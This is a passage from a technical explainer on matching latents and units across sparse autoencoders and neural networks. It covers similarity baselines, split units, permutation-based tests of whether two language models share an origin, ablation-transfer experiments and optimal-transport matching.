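The Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose are closer to the second case, with one cluster of high cosines and one of low ones. In their example pair with cosine 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and in the pair at 0.75 both respond to percentage signs. In the pair at 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and the other to punctuation marks. For examples below 0.7, however, they deliberately chose pairs in which one latent had a good explanation and the other a poor one, so these examples are not typical.

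It helps to plot the baseline's similarities on the same axes. A cut-off at the baseline's 99th percentile lets through about 1% of forced pairs, which could be more than 300 pairs among 32,768 latents. A pair can also pass the cut-off while being only weakly similar. A cosine of 0.3 is twice the chance level for these SAEs, but projecting one vector onto the other would keep only 9% of its squared length.

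### Letting units share a partner

In 2015 Li and colleagues compared one-to-one matching with nearest-neighbour matching, which lets several units share a partner. They used four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights.

One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave most of the 96 first-layer channels the same partner, especially the highly correlated channels. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units for the same subspace. For example, if one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner. Even the nearest-neighbour correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3, so some channels had no close counterpart under either method.

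The choice of rule seems to matter less in SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules' sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. This is consistent with the older result, because their figure covers latents with a cosine of at least 0.7, and the rules tend to disagree about units with poor matches. The threshold alone doesn't guarantee the overlap, since two latents at right angles can both have a cosine of 0.7 with the vector halfway between them.

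Comparing each unit's similarity to its assigned partner with its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other network is more informative than choosing between the two matching rules. If the nearest neighbour is close but the assigned partner is not, the algorithm has probably assigned that neighbour to another unit. If both similarities are low, the other network probably has no single unit like it.

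Nearest-neighbour averages are hard to compare across networks of different widths, because a wider network offers more candidates. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have three units each, all unrelated. A third network, Z, contains copies of all six. X and Y each score a perfect 1 against Z but 0 against each other, so someone who saw only the scores with Z might conclude that X and Y were alike. A one-to-one matching that leaves Z's surplus units unused has the same problem.

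### Units that split

When SAE A has a single latent for dogs and B has two, a one-to-one matching has to pair the extra latent with something unrelated. Looking up each B latent's nearest neighbour in A reveals the split, because both of B's dog latents have the same nearest neighbour. Looking up neighbours from A to B doesn't reveal it, because A's dog latent still gets only one partner.

One can then test the split by adding the activations of the two candidates. If A's latent is split between them, the sum should match it much better than either does alone. When the candidates are unknown, one can search for them with a regression. Li and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that keeps most of its weights at zero, to predict each unit from the units of the other network. They concluded that the relationship between two layers might consist of relationships between small groups of units.

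### Choosing pairs on one signal and testing them on another

Using the same data to pair units and measure their similarity inflates the measured similarity, because of the chance correlations described earlier. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore pairs units on one set of stimuli and computes their correlations on another.

Testing the pairs on new inputs guards against matches that arose by chance in the original sample, but testing them with a second kind of signal is a stronger check. For example, one can match SAE latents by their decoder vectors and then check whether the partners are active on the same tokens. The second signal should not duplicate the first. Patil and colleagues initialize each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, as many SAE recipes do. At initialization, matching by encoders and matching by decoders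 give the same pairing even for two random dictionaries, so their agreement is not evidence that the pairs are real counterparts. Training weakens the link between encoder and decoder but does not necessarily remove it.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the agreement between two matchings to test whether one model descends from another. Two models count as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they learned from the same data. Developers could use the test to enforce licences, and auditors could use it to trace where an open-weight model came from.

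The simplest version of the test uses the order of the units. Fine-tuning leaves each unit recognisable in its original position, so matching a model to its descendant should return nearly the original order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, because random initialisation and ordinary training treat all hidden units alike. This gives exact p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. But anyone can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning.

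The robust version uses the structure of feed-forward layers in many language models, which compute

$$D\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, one in the gate matrix $G$ and one in the matrix $U$, known as the up projection. Zhu and colleagues match the units once by their values of $Gx$ and again by their values of $Ux$. A shuffle moves both together, so related models should still give nearly the same pairing twice. Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement of the two permutations of $h$ units, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with Spearman's rank correlation,

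$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-\pi'(i))^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

convert it to a p-value and combine the values from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs of models with the architecture of Llama 7B. For all 69 related pairs, the result was below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that standard double precision handles normally. For the 141 independent pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be, although there is no proof that the results must follow this pattern. The test still worked after they replaced single feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned model with layers twice as wide, trained from scratch. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into Llama 3.2 3B. In the first of these layers, the matching suggested that the 8,192 remaining units came from all over the original 14,336.

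If two matchings agree on a share $f$ of the units and are otherwise unrelated, $r$ is about $f$. With $h$ hidden units, chance typically shifts $r$ by about $1/\sqrt h$, or about 0.01 for the 11,008 units in a layer of these models. Agreement on even 3% of the units would therefore be noticeable in a single layer. The results for independent pairs looked like chance, so the two signals can rarely have picked the same partner.

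That does not rule out real counterparts. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights in $U$ and $D$ leaves the model's output unchanged, so about half of any true counterparts could have $Ux$ values of opposite sign, and matching by signed cosine would miss them. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random weights. The test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. At least one of four p-values would be as low as 0.03 by chance about one time in ten, so this is at most a hint that common units emerge with training.

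### Removing a feature and its match

Researchers often want to know whether two matched features do the same thing inside the model, which similarity can only suggest. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, from November 2026, tests this by intervention. It removes a latent's contribution at one layer of an image model, lets the later layers run, and records the change $\delta$ in the output. It then does the same with the latent's Hungarian match in another SAE, which gives a change $\delta'$. The error is

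$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

with both sums over held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the right effect at half the strength would just pass.

The experiment used five SAEs in each of three settings, with 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A strong match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors.

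| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |
| Sampled latents that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 of 640 | 211 of 640 | 368 of 640 |

Every pair that passed in these settings had a high cosine, but some pairs with high cosines failed. The controls suggest that pairs are unlikely to pass by luck. When the SAEs' decoder vectors stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed either, and one of 5,120 pairs passed when the SAEs were trained on Gaussian noise.

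Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and still fail the test for real counterparts. In one check, each SAE was matched with a copy of itself that had the same decoder vectors but had its encoder vectors moved to different latents. All 640 matched pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and all of them failed.

A formula for the error at the edited layer itself helps explain the failures. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ the norm of the match's activations divided by the norm of the first latent's. The error at that layer is

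$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

For given cosines, this is lowest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. It can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot pass at this layer, however well the activations agree. Some strong matches fail only because the 0.7 rule is looser than the test. But even with the tolerance doubled to 0.5, at least 95 of the 512 strong matches at DINOv2's layer 6 would still fail.

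Stricter cosine thresholds do much better. A rule that requires cosines of at least 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, both fitted on a separate set of SAEs, predicted 2,982 passes across the three settings. Only 20 of those pairs failed, but the rule also rejected 189 pairs that passed. Using the error at the edited layer instead reduced the total mistakes from 209 to 91 among 7,680 pairs, and it doesn't require running the later layers. However, it is an imperfect substitute for the error at the output. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

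The formula also applies to split latents. For one half of an evenly split latent, $c=1$ and $\rho=r=\sqrt{1/2}$. The error is 0.5, so the pair fails, although removing both halves together would give an error of zero.

Splits of this kind seem to explain few of the failures. In the experiment, replacing each match with up to eight latents of the second SAE added at most five passes per setting. Using a weighted combination of all the latents added between 41 and 62 passes, but turned at most 11 weak matches into passes in any setting. These figures come from two image models and one type of SAE, so the share of failures explained by splits could be quite different for language models.

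### Leaving units unmatched, or dividing them

If one-to-one matching doesn't fit, one can change what the problem requires of each unit.

| Problem | Units of A | Units of B | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, equal sizes | Exactly one partner | Exactly one partner | Forces pairs |
| Nearest neighbour | Exactly one partner | Any number of partners | No unit of A can stay unmatched |
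| One-to-one with rejection | At most one partner | At most one partner | Cannot represent a split |
| Soft matching | Must give away a fixed weight | Must receive a fixed weight | No unit can stay unmatched |

Rejection at a fixed price suits units without counterparts. With costs $c_{ij}=1-s_{ij}$ and a limit $L=1-\tau$, the objective that Siv and colleagues study is equivalent to choosing any set of pairs $M$ that uses no unit twice and maximises

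$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M}(s_{ij}-\tau).$$

A pair must now exceed $\tau$ to be included, and one can set $\tau$ from a baseline. Deleting weak pairs after an ordinary matching can give a worse result, because the matching may already have split an excellent pair to form two mediocre ones, as the earlier example with a cost limit showed. An ordinary solver can handle the new objective by using the capped costs from that example.

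Soft matching lets a unit divide its weight among several partners. Khosla and Williams give each of A's $N_A$ units a weight of $1/N_A$ and each of B's $N_B$ units a weight of $1/N_B$. They then look for the cheapest way to move all the weight from A to B, as if shipping goods between warehouses:

$$\min_{P\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert a_i-a'_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_A},\ \ \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_B}.$$

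This is an optimal transport problem. The resulting distance is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so if X and Y are both very close to Z, they must also be close to each other. In the example with six copied units, X and Y each score 0.5 against Z instead of 1.

When the two sides have the same number of units, soft matching requires a doubly stochastic matrix, up to a constant factor. By Birkhoff's theorem, some permutation is then optimal, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also notes. Soft matching therefore doesn't help when a feature in one SAE is split into several in another SAE of the same size.

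Even when the two sets of latents differ in size, weighting the latents within each set equally can force a false link. Suppose A has latents for dogs and trains, and B has latents for small dogs, large dogs and trains. A's dog latent has a weight of 1/2, but B's two dog latents have a total weight of 2/3. The missing 1/6 has to come from A's train latent.

Weighting latents by how much they are used, as Suvorikova and colleagues do with activation energy, would fix this example. If dogs and trains each account for half the energy in both SAEs, and B's two dog latents account for a quarter each, all the weight goes to latents for the same concept. The weight of a latent with no counterpart would still have to go somewhere, unless the transport problem also included a penalty for leaving weight unmatched and allowed that option.
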